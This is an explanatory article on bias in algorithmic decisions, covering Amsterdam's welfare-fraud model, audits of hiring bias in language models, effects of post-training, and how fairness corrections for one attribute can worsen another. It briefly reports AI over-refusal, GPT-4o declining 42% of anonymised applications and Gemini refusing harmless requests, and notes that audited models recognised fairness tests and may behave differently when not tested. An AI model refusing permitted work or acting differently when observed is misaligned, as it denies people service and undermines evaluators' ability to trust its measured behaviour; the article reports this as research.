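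The city could not have been certain that its caseworkers were unbiased either. A month before the decision, the mayor and aldermen had agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. They wrote this in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), a reply to the city's court of audit, and promised to discuss with the council how far the city could go in excluding bias, and at what cost.

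Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had a better argument for stopping. He argued that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The pilot results reported by Lighthouse Reports support him, because the model found problems no more reliably than caseworkers did.

But the decision did not settle which process was fairer. During the pilot the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, according to Lighthouse Reports, so the city could not compare the two on the same applicants. The city then went back to the caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several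 times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

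## Whether newer language models favour the groups older ones disfavoured

Amsterdam tested one model on its residents. Language models are easier to study because researchers can send them thousands of invented job applications and compare the answers. Several recent audits have found that these models slightly favour women and Black applicants, while human employers in similar experiments have favoured white applicants. A common explanation is *overcorrection*, meaning that developers trained the models not to discriminate against these groups and went too far.

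Language models are trained in two main stages. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, often called alignment training, developers use example answers, ratings and other feedback to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids offensive answers. The favouritism should arise in post-training if overcorrection explains it.

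### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of résumés

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They ran a *paired audit*, which compares decisions on two cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real American job adverts. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second test compared men's and women's names in the same way, with 48,048 pairs per model.

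Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes only for the white candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only for the Black candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If the names had no systematic effect, the split would be roughly even, and chance would almost never produce a split of 953 to 443. Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers in their experiment with 108 large American companies, which was the template for the audit.

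Six of the 14 models show the range of results:

| Model | Candidates offered an interview (race test) | Race gap, in points | Sex gap, in points | Pairs in which the answer differed by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 2.1 in favour of white names | 1.9 in favour of men | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | Not significant | 5.8 in favour of women | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 0.6 in favour of Black names | 1.9 in favour of women | 3.8% |
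| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 3.0 in favour of Black names | 0.8 in favour of women | 15.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1.6 in favour of Black names | 0.7 in favour of women | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | Not significant | Not significant | 7.4% |

Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, and the other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are not significant under a stricter test that corrects for the number of models. Ten of the 12 later models in the sex test favoured women, and the other two showed no significant gap.

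Most of these gaps are small by American regulators' standard. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, and a value below 0.8 draws scrutiny under United States hiring guidelines. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, has a ratio of about 0.93. But Claude 3 Haiku offered interviews to about 22% of the men and 28% of the women, a ratio of 0.79. GPT-3.5-turbo turned down so few people that even a 2.1-point gap meant it rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often than white ones.

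A model with no average gap may still give different answers when the name changes. GPT-5.4-mini's answers differed within a pair more often than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but the differences went in both directions about equally. Some may be due to random variation or to particular names. Whatever the cause, some applicants would have got a different answer under another name.

### Only one model from 2023

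Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias changed direction between generations of models. Their older generation consists only of GPT-3.5-turbo, and other studies of models from that period got different results. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 study *JobFair* found that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries it covered. In 2023, Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or sex, though Gao and colleagues object that the résumés in that study differed in more than the name. Also in 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude 2 model favoured women and non-white people across a range of decisions. At least some models from 2023 therefore already favoured the same groups that newer models do.

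Gao and colleagues also report that the race and sex gaps move together across models, and suggest that one kind of alignment training shifts both. Their published figures only weakly support this. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without GPT-3.5-turbo, it is about −0.07. Among the later models, how far a model favours Black names barely predicts how far it favours women. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, had by far the largest gap in favour of women but no significant race gap.

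The results for the three OpenAI models in the table are consistent with developers first overcorrecting for bias and then fixing the overcorrection, but the models differ in more than age. Release date also predicts bias poorly elsewhere in the audit. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap of any model, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released four months later, had no significant race gap.

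### Why other audits disagree

Some of the strongest evidence of bias against Black applicants comes from embedding models rather than chatbots. Embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers so that a computer can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that these models favoured white names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%, and that Black men did worst. Developers train embedding models mainly for search, not conversation, so the models may have had little of the training that would make a chatbot careful about race. An employer may use both kinds, with an embedding model selecting the résumés that a chatbot then assesses.

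The result also depends on which people are compared. An and colleagues (2025) asked five chatbots to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but Black men got lower ones. The race gaps that Gao and colleagues report combine men and women, so we can't tell from them whether Black men benefited from the change.

The results for sex are more consistent. Rozado (2026) tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all preferred women. The Japanese study by Hoffstedde and colleagues found the same preference in a country where women hold only about 11% of managerial posts. The researchers put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 men's and 12 women's names. Five models scored every version from 1 to 10, and the women's versions scored 0.16 points higher on average. The women's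 versions also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. The résumés were American ones that a language model had rewritten in Japanese, so they may not resemble what Japanese recruiters see, but this cannot explain why the men's and women's versions of the same résumé scored differently.

An instruction to ignore the candidate's name and sex made no significant difference in the Japanese study. Removing the names eliminated the gap because the men's and women's versions were then identical. But GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the applications when a privacy tool had replaced the names with a placeholder.

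Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that a warning against discrimination removed most bias in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the warning. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

The wording of a job advert can still put women and non-white candidates at a disadvantage. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Adverts written in assertive, "agentic" language lowered the scores of female candidates, and warmer, "communal" language partly undid this. Adverts with coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The same model could therefore favour a woman for one vacancy and a man for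 another because the adverts are worded differently.

The audits disagree even when they test the same model, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had no significant sex gap in the American audit by Gao and colleagues, but clearly favoured women in the Japanese one. For Llama-3.3-70B it was the other way round. The two audits used different languages, résumé formats and names, and models answered yes or no in one and gave scores in the other, so the results cannot show which difference was responsible.

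Finally, a model could slightly favour Black names in a paired audit and still select Black applicants less often in practice. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could happen. The study used about 10,000 real applications with the names removed, and GPT-4o passed 66% of the Black applicants, 69% of the white ones and 77% of the Asian ones. These gaps must come from the rest of the application, such as education and work history, and may partly reflect real differences in suitability. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing model that did better in the study.

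### The most recent audits

The latest audits mostly find little or no difference between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests.

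In the audit's yes-or-no hiring test, the average gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and the margin of error makes a gap much larger than half a point unlikely. The models rated Black names about 0.05 higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was too uncertain to count as a finding. The audit used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, so it is weaker evidence of how the models would treat a wide range of applicants. The models also identified the most obvious tests as fairness tests, and they may behave differently when they don't detect a test.

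Qwen3.5-397B was in both this audit and the one by Gao and colleagues, who found that it favoured Black names by one point. The two results may not conflict, because an audit with 24,024 pairs can detect a small gap that a smaller audit would miss.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four more downloadable models in *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026). They compared the scores that résumés received with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian men's and women's names. Three of the models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. Its typical score for the same surgeon's résumé was 78 with a Hispanic man's name and 85 with a South Asian woman's. An employer therefore cannot assume that a new model is even-handed. The researchers also gave résumés Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes and tribes, and found no significant overall effect in any of the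 models.

### Overcorrection outside hiring

The clearest case of overcorrection involved generated images. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, after users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

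Image generators learn from existing pictures, and without a correction they may show nearly every doctor as a white man. Google was trying to solve this problem. Adding variety makes sense when someone requests "a doctor", because doctors vary, but it gives a false answer when the request determines who should appear.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues studied this kind of mistake in text, using about 16,000 questions they wrote to test whether models can tell when groups should be treated differently. American law, for example, makes men but not women liable for a military draft, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. In other questions the groups should be treated the same, so a model can't score well by always distinguishing between them. Some questions concern facts and others values, such as whether an insult does more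 harm to one group than to another. People can reasonably dispute the value questions, so a low score on those is weaker evidence of a fault.

They tested ten models and found that doing well on ordinary bias tests did not guarantee doing well on these. Some existing methods for reducing bias could make the results worse. This failure is different from favouring one group. For example, a model that tells a woman she must register for the draft is wrong because it treats the sexes equally.

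Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, looked for signs that efforts at inclusion had created new biases. They first gave OpenAI's models short, childlike sentences and asked who might have written them. Maier (2026), in *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down*, describes the results on a scale from 0, where a model always chose the stereotypical sex, to 1, where it always chose the other. The models almost never attributed sentences with feminine stereotypes, such as one about a favourite doll, to boys, with all three scoring 0.05 or less. They attributed sentences with masculine stereotypes, such as playing football, to girls much more often, with scores of 0.54 for GPT-3.5, 0.31 for GPT-4 and 0.25 for GPT-4o.

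In these scores, the asymmetry was strongest in GPT-3.5 and shrank in the later models, which does not fit the idea that overcorrection arrived with newer models. GPT-3.5 is also the model family that favoured men in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

In a second series of experiments, Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, it answered 1 every time for harassing or abusing a woman, but averaged 3.3 for harassing a man and 4.2 for abusing a man. Sacrificing one person's life averaged 3.6. For torture, which is less central to debates about equality between the sexes, the difference was small (4.3 for a woman and 4.7 for a man). GPT-4 also agreed with a woman using violence against a man for this purpose, but not with a man using violence against a woman.

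GPT-4's answers are hard to defend as a moral position. They showed stronger opposition to harassing a woman than to killing someone, but when the researchers asked the model to rank the acts without mentioning anyone's sex, it ranked harassment as the least serious and killing as the most serious.

The experiments do not show where the asymmetry came from, though Fulgu and Capraro see in them a warning about how developers manage inclusion. People also tend to judge harm to women more harshly than harm to men, so GPT-4 could have learned part of the pattern from human writing. Developers may also have trained it specifically to reject harassment and abuse of women. Maier reports that when GPT-3.5 was asked why it had attributed a sentence to a girl, its answers sometimes included the word "diversity". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model's explanation of an answer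 may not describe what produced it.

### What changes during alignment training

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases in six models across three tasks. All 22 sex biases it found favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The paper suggests overcorrection as a possible cause, but notes that a clean test would compare a base model with its post-trained version. Two hiring studies from 2026 made this comparison, each with ten pairs of models.

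In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status. Being a woman raised a candidate's odds of selection by roughly 3% in the base models and about 13% after post-training. For being Black, the increase rose from 2% to about 10%. The penalty for disability also grew, from about 3% to about 8%.

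These results are good evidence that post-training increases the advantages, but they do not fit the simplest account of overcorrection. The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so on average developers had no opposite bias to overcorrect.

The base models chose almost at random, and post-training also increased the weight they gave to qualifications, by a factor of between 3.4 and 4.5. The effects of sex and race grew only slightly more, by a factor of about 5. Much of that growth may therefore have come from the models learning to do the task, which made an existing preference easier to see. The disability penalty grew by a smaller factor than the weight on qualifications did.

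Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, used names to indicate race and sex instead of stating them, and found much smaller changes. Post-training moved the average model by between 1 and 1.5 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 accounted for nearly all of the change on race. Their base versions had favoured white names by about 7 points, and their post-trained versions were within about a point of equal treatment. The largest change on sex was in Nemotron Nano 3, where an existing advantage for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points.

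The use of labels could explain why the two studies differ. A résumé that states a candidate's race signals it more clearly than a name does, and may resemble the examples developers use to teach models about discrimination. Real résumés usually contain names and seldom state race, so the smaller effects are probably a better guide to ordinary screening. However, the two studies also used mostly different models, and neither compared labels with names directly.

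The most consistent change Bone and colleagues found was against older applicants. Post-training lowered the selection rate of candidates over 45 relative to those under 35 in eight of the ten models. The average shift was 3.6 points, and Granite 4 went from no gap to a 10-point gap. Older applicants were also more likely to be rejected by at least nine of the ten post-trained models, which would matter if many employers used similar models. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed claims to proceed that Workday's screening software discriminated against older workers, women and Black applicants.

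Overcorrection in favour of disadvantaged groups cannot explain a shift against older or disabled people. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in Olmo 3's published training data. Among the examples meant to teach safe behaviour, those arguing for equal treatment were 34% less common for disability than for sex, and 40% less common than for race. This suggests that models learn to favour the groups discussed most in their training data, but the researchers did not test this by retraining the model on different examples.

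A study of invented characters also points to causes other than deliberate attempts at fairness. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) had models write about workers whose sex the prompts did not state, after each stage of post-training. Compared with the base model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.3 times as high after training on example answers, 2.8 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.1 times after a last stage that rewards answers a computer can check. That last stage typically uses tasks such as mathematics problems, which are unlikely to be intended to teach a model about women at work. The models still tended to put women and men in stereotypical occupations.

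Post-training is therefore a likely cause of much of the favouritism in current models. But it includes many kinds of training, and none of these studies separates the effect of training against discrimination from the rest. Researchers could test this directly by training the same base model twice, with and without the examples about discrimination, and running the same hiring audit on both versions. Olmo 3's published data make this experiment possible.

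## Corrections for one attribute that worsen another

In the hiring studies just described, the post-training that favoured women and Black applicants also disadvantaged older applicants in most models. This can happen because everyone belongs to several groups at once. An employer who raises women's chances also changes the chances of carers, immigrants and older people, depending on what share of each group are women.

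### How closing one gap can hurt a third group

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to an employer. It selects 20% of the applicants who care for children or relatives and 50% of everyone else, whatever their sex. Because 60% of the women and 20% of the men are carers, it selects 32% of women and 44% of men. To close this gap, it adds six percentage points to every woman's chance of selection and subtracts six from every man's.

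| Applicants | Number | Selected before | Selected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are carers | 600 | 120 (20%) | 156 (26%) |
| Other women | 400 | 200 (50%) | 224 (56%) |
| Men who are carers | 200 | 40 (20%) | 28 (14%) |
| Other men | 800 | 400 (50%) | 352 (44%) |
| All women | 1,000 | 320 (32%) | 380 (38%) |
| All men | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 380 (38%) |

The correction closed the gap between the sexes, but it lowered male carers' chance from 20% to 14%. Women who are not carers were never at a disadvantage, and they now have the best chance of any group. The employer was penalising carers, but the correction adjusted for sex instead.

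Comparing all carers with everyone else would suggest that the correction had helped carers. Their selection rate rises from 20% to 23% while the rate for others falls from 50% to 48%, so the gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 25. The harm to male carers only shows up in a comparison of subgroups. The employer could have closed both gaps by ending the penalty on carers instead and filling the same 760 places with 38% of every group, but only if it had known that this penalty was the cause.

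The example simplifies an argument from *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups* (Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2020), whose own simulation is more extreme and uses coloured shapes instead of people. Translated to people, the employer underrates carers by 1.5 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread in scores) and overrates women by 0.5. But 80% of women are carers, compared with 20% of men, so the bias against carers lowers women's average rating by 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9 more than men's. This outweighs the 0.5 advantage women get, so they look like the disadvantaged sex. A quota for women then takes places from male carers, who were already the worst off, and gives some of those places to women who are not carers, who were the best off.

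In further simulations, a quota raised the average true ability of the people selected when the two attributes were unrelated, but sometimes lowered it when they were strongly related. This happened, for example, when the employer heavily penalised caregiving but did not penalise women for being women.

Smirnov and colleagues also calculated what quotas would do in four real data sets, and in each one some under-represented group became even more under-represented. For example, they ranked 5,779 employees of the city of Chicago by hourly pay. A quota giving women a proportional share of the best-paid positions would make part-time men, who were already rare in those positions, even rarer. The calculations don't account for how people might respond to a real quota.

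### When the other gap widens

The carers example has a simple rule behind it. If a correction adds t points to every woman's chance and takes t from every man's, then for any other group

change in the group's selection rate = t × (share who are women − share who are men)

Three quarters of the carers are women, so the carers' rate rises by 6 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 3 points. The rate would fall for a disadvantaged group of mostly men.

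Suppose an employer has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and 20% of the women and 60% of the men are immigrants. The employer selects 60% of native-born men, 50% of immigrant men, 40% of native-born women and 30% of immigrant women, which is 54% of all men and 38% of all women. To close this gap, the employer lowers the selection rate by eight points for both groups of men and raises it by eight points for both groups of women. The rate for immigrants then falls from 45% to 41%, while the rate for native-born applicants rises from about 47% to 49%. The gap between immigrants and native-born applicants grows from less than two points to more than eight.

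Immigrants faced a ten-point penalty within each sex both before and after the correction, so the correction didn't create it. The original gap looked small only because most immigrants were men, whom the employer favoured. Even so, 600 immigrant men now have a lower chance than before.

### Eleven corrections on five data sets

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) measured how often real corrections for one attribute widen the gap on another. They tested 11 methods on five public data sets, one each on income, reoffending and credit card default and two on health care use. Each data set records two protected attributes, such as sex and race. The researchers corrected four kinds of model for one attribute at a time and measured the gap on the other in three ways, which gave 120 comparisons per method. On average, the gap on the untargeted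 attribute widened in 57.5% of comparisons, and in 29.1% the increase was large and statistically significant.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because random variation would widen the gap about half the time even if the corrections had no effect on the other attribute. The researchers also measured the size of each gap regardless of its direction, so almost any change to a gap that started near zero counted as widening.

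The 29.1% is much stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce such a result in only about one comparison in a hundred. But "large" here describes how consistent the change was across 20 repeated runs. Roughly, when corrected and uncorrected runs were paired at random, the corrected run had to have the wider gap in at least 71% of pairs. A change of one percentage point could therefore count as large if it appeared reliably.

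Results also varied widely between methods. Five of the 11, including all three that change the training objective, caused about nine tenths of the large losses. A fourth changes only uncertain decisions, favouring the disadvantaged group over the advantaged one, and it caused large losses in 68% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues explain that in a model biased by both sex and race, the uncertain cases are often white women and non-white men, who each have one advantage and one disadvantage. A correction for sex then helps the white women and harms the non-white men, which widens the gap between races. The fifth method, Fair-SMOTE, generates artificial training records to balance the sexes, which can unbalance the races.

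Other methods were much safer. Reweighting, which Amsterdam used, widened the gap for the other attribute in 49% of comparisons, about as often as chance would, and by a large amount in only 2.5%. A method that equalises error rates by adjusting the model's outputs widened it in 22.5%, so its side effects were usually helpful. This method works partly by changing some decisions at random, which weakens the link between decisions and everything else about a person. Some of the benefit may therefore be levelling down, where a gap narrows because the better-off group is treated worse.

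Chen and colleagues also found that spillovers were less often harmful when the two advantages tended to go together (a correlation of −0.64), as the rule above would predict. In the credit card data, where the advantaged sex and the advantaged age group overlapped slightly less than expected by chance, correcting for one attribute widened the gap on the other in about 80% of comparisons. In the reoffending data, where the overlap was slightly greater than chance, this happened in 37%. But the analysis covers only five data sets, and the two health surveys among them had different results, about 69% and 50%, despite almost identical correlations between attributes.

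The correlations between attributes were also very weak, between −0.07 and 0.10. With a correlation of −0.07, closing a 12-point gap by moving everyone equally would widen the other gap by less than one point, which is too little to explain the worst results. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, tested Fair-SMOTE on the same five data sets and found that it nearly doubled the gap in selection rates on the untargeted attribute. On average, it did not narrow that gap on the attribute it was supposed to correct either. How a method works evidently matters more than how far the groups overlap.

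The same study suggests that harmful spillover is avoidable in this kind of model. Of the seven methods it compared, Fair-SMOTE and a related method had large side effects, while the other five changed the untargeted gaps by less than 5% on average. But a method with a small average effect can still do harm in particular cases. FairMask, one of these five, had caused large losses in 18% of the comparisons that Chen and colleagues made.

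### StereoSet and the 160 interventions

Spillover is harder to measure in language models, because tests often compare sentences instead of decisions about people. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) used a test called *StereoSet*. One item introduces a Hispanic neighbour and offers three possible next sentences. The stereotyped one is that he doesn't speak English, the opposite is that he went to college and is a teacher, and the third is an irrelevant remark about dogs. The test records which sentences the model assigns higher probabilities to.

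This produces two percentages. The *stereotype score* is the share of items in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence to its opposite, and the ideal is 50%. The *coherence score* is the share in which it prefers at least one of the relevant sentences to the irrelevant one, and the ideal is 100%. The researchers combined them:

combined score = coherence × (the smaller of stereotype and 100 − stereotype) ÷ 50

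One study applied four correction methods to ten models, targeting stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession one at a time. Of these 160 interventions, 20.6% significantly improved the combined score for the targeted attribute. Each intervention was also scored on the three untargeted attributes, and 31.5% of those scores significantly worsened.

The combined score can fall even when stereotyping falls, so this result does not mean that bias increased in 31.5% of cases. A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40 ÷ 50 = 72. If a correction lowers the stereotype score to 56 but also lowers coherence to 80, the result is 80 × 44 ÷ 50 = 70.4. The combined score falls because the model, though less stereotyped, has become worse at telling sense from nonsense.

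Many of the corrections also failed to reduce the bias they targeted. Adding a warning against bias to the prompt lowered the stereotype score for the targeted attribute in only 45% of runs, which is unsurprising because seven of the ten models were base models, not trained to follow instructions. Two methods that removed a bias "direction" from the model's internal activity succeeded in 35% and 42.5% of runs. BiasEdit, which changes some of the model's internal settings, succeeded in 72.5%, but the researchers had also trained it on StereoSet items. Corrections for stereotypes about professions lowered even the combined score for professions, by about three points on average. Much of the harm therefore looks like general damage to small models rather than one group gaining at another's expense.

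Religion showed both the most helpful and the most harmful spillovers. Chand and colleagues suggest that models connect religion closely with other attributes, but they also mention that the small sample may explain the result. The test had only 78 items on religion, compared with 976 on race. If the model changes its preference on five items, the stereotype score for religion can move by more than six points, while the score for race moves by half a point. Antonio Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that apparent violations in small groups are often noise.

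The three largest helpful spillovers all came from BiasEdit. The model also became more coherent in two of them, but its coherence fell by more than 20% in the third. A helpful spillover on the stereotype score therefore needs the same coherence check as a harmful spillover on the combined score.

### Training against gender bias

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) used *BBQ*, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. In one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must choose which one is a good teacher. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The clear version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has many bad reviews, so the right answer is the man.

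The researchers fine-tuned three models on pairs of right and wrong answers to 3,847 questions about gender. They then tested the models on other gender questions and on nine other attributes, counting transgender identity separately. Average accuracy rose on every attribute in every model. The gains averaged 14.5 points across attributes for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

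These averages concealed a loss on ambiguous questions about physical appearance:

| Model | Appearance, ambiguous | Appearance, clear | Race, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 88.7% → 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 68.5% → 80.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 94.8% → 96.3% |

Llama also did significantly worse on ambiguous questions about disability and sexual orientation. But across nine untargeted attributes and three models, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose in 19 of 27 cases and fell in eight, and five of those drops were significant. On clear questions, accuracy rose in all 27 cases.

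The drop in accuracy on appearance questions may or may not mean the models became less fair. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question names one of two people, and accuracy doesn't measure how often that is the person the stereotype suggests. A model that names each equally often is guessing more but not treating either group worse. The models became much better at naming the right person when the evidence was clear, so they may have become more willing to name someone. That can't be the full explanation, because the same training made them more willing to answer "nobody can tell" on questions about race.

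The gains call for similar caution. Paraschou and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same kind of question, so part of the improvement on other attributes may come from the models learning the format. The published tables also contain mistakes, such as a p-value of 1.611 (a p-value is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1), but the figures for appearance are consistent with the overall accuracies.

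### Removing stereotypes from the training text

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning stereotypes. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026) changed the text of English Wikipedia in three ways. They removed sentences that a detector flagged as stereotyping one group, removed every sentence that mentioned the group, or swapped references to two groups, such as men and women. They trained two small models, TinyBERT and GPT-2, on the changed text and measured stereotyping about six groups with StereoSet.

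Stereotyping about the targeted group usually fell, but the effects on other groups were hard to predict. Removing stereotypes about women from GPT-2's training text made the model more stereotyped about men and Muslims. Removing stereotypes about men made it less stereotyped about both men and women, but again more stereotyped about Muslims. Swapping male and female references reduced its stereotyping about all six groups.

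In one test on a larger model, the researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B further on text that didn't mention women. Its stereotype score for women improved from 70.7 to 66.3. The scores for men, white people and Muslims also improved, but those for Black people and Christians worsened by 1.3 points each.

It is hard to know how much of this is spillover. Zheng and colleagues trained each model only once per setting and did not test the changes for significance. Two models trained on identical text from different random starting points could also differ by a point or two. They also compared the further-trained LLaMA-2 with the original, so some of the change may come from training on more Wikipedia text rather than from the missing sentences.

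The researchers take the unpredictability as a sign that the content of the text is not the only cause. For example, removing stereotypes about men made TinyBERT less stereotyped about Christians, but removing stereotypes about Christians made it more stereotyped about men. If the two sets of stereotypes just appeared in the same sentences, removing either set should have reduced the other. This is a reasonable argument against that explanation, but random variation between training runs would produce the same lopsided pattern.

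### Are the concepts entangled?

Chand and colleagues attribute spillover to *entangled representations*. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept such as gender. If the directions for gender, race and religion overlap, changing one will disturb the others. Chand and colleagues think models learn this overlap from text in which religion often appears alongside ethnicity, gender roles and particular jobs. But their main evidence for entanglement is the spillover it is meant to explain.

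In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) used a tool that breaks the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B into many separate features, switched some of these off, and tested the model on two tasks. The first was recognising which names usually belong to which sex or race, which is legitimate knowledge. The second was assigning sexes and races to 41 professions, where any strong pattern counted as bias.

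Switching off one set of features reduced gender bias by 6% and slightly improved the recognition of names. Racial bias was harder to correct. The best set of features reduced it by 34% and lowered recognition by 2%, but one way of choosing features increased racial bias by over 95%, and another lowered recognition by 14.5% for little benefit.

They also measured how correcting the model's assumptions about the education each profession requires affected gender and racial bias. One set of features reduced education bias by 31% and gender bias by 4%, but increased racial bias by 3%. Another set increased education bias by 75.5% instead of reducing it, yet reduced gender bias by 9.7% and racial bias by 9.4%. These results suggest that the biases share some mechanisms, but they don't support the idea that correcting one bias inevitably worsens another.

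Spillover can also happen without entanglement. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Wring Out the Bias* for *projection*, a popular method that removes the part of a list of numbers that points in an unwanted direction. They studied models that match images with text. These models compare two lists by the angle between them, so only the relative size of each part matters.

Suppose the list for "a photo of a doctor" has a length of 5, with a component of 3 in the direction of gender. Removing that component leaves a length of 4, because 3² + 4² = 5². The rest of the list hasn't changed, but it now makes up a larger proportion of the total. Every association at right angles to gender grows by the same factor:

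original length ÷ remaining length = 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25

A lean of 0.08 towards pictures of white people would become 0.10. This example is close to the real situation, because the gender and race directions were almost at right angles in the models that Gerych and colleagues tested. When the directions overlap, the formula has a second term that can increase or reduce the other bias, so the effect of projection is harder to predict and sometimes smaller.

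Two of the four methods that Chand and colleagues tested were forms of projection. Language models also rescale their internal activity, so some of the spillover in that study might have the same cause.

Zheng and colleagues looked for a mechanism in their models' attention, the process that determines which words influence which others. Attention barely changed even when stereotype scores did, so it is an unlikely explanation, but entanglement could be in other parts of a model.

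### Methods designed to limit side effects

The most obvious remedy is to correct for several attributes together. Chen and colleagues did this with all 11 methods and measured the widest gap between any two subgroups, such as white men and non-white women. The three best methods, which included reweighting, narrowed this gap in at least 90% of comparisons. The method that changes uncertain decisions narrowed it in fewer than 7%. On average, correcting for two attributes reduced accuracy by 2.4%, only slightly more than the 2.1% for correcting for one. But the loss on F1, a score that combines precision with the true positive rate, roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%.

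Engineers can also correct for one attribute after another. Chand and colleagues suggest trying this, starting with the attributes most independent of the rest. Chen and colleagues warn that the second correction can undo the first. For example, if engineers weight the training data to balance the sexes and then again to balance the races, the sexes may no longer be balanced.

Xiao and colleagues' method avoids this problem by recording some of the successful men in the training data as women until sex and success are no longer correlated. It changes nothing else about them, including their race, so engineers can then correct for race in the same way without undoing the correction for sex. One version roughly halved three measures of bias for the targeted attribute and changed the gaps for untargeted attributes by less than half a percent on average. When the researchers applied it to two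 attributes, it narrowed the widest subgroup gap in 97.8% of comparisons.

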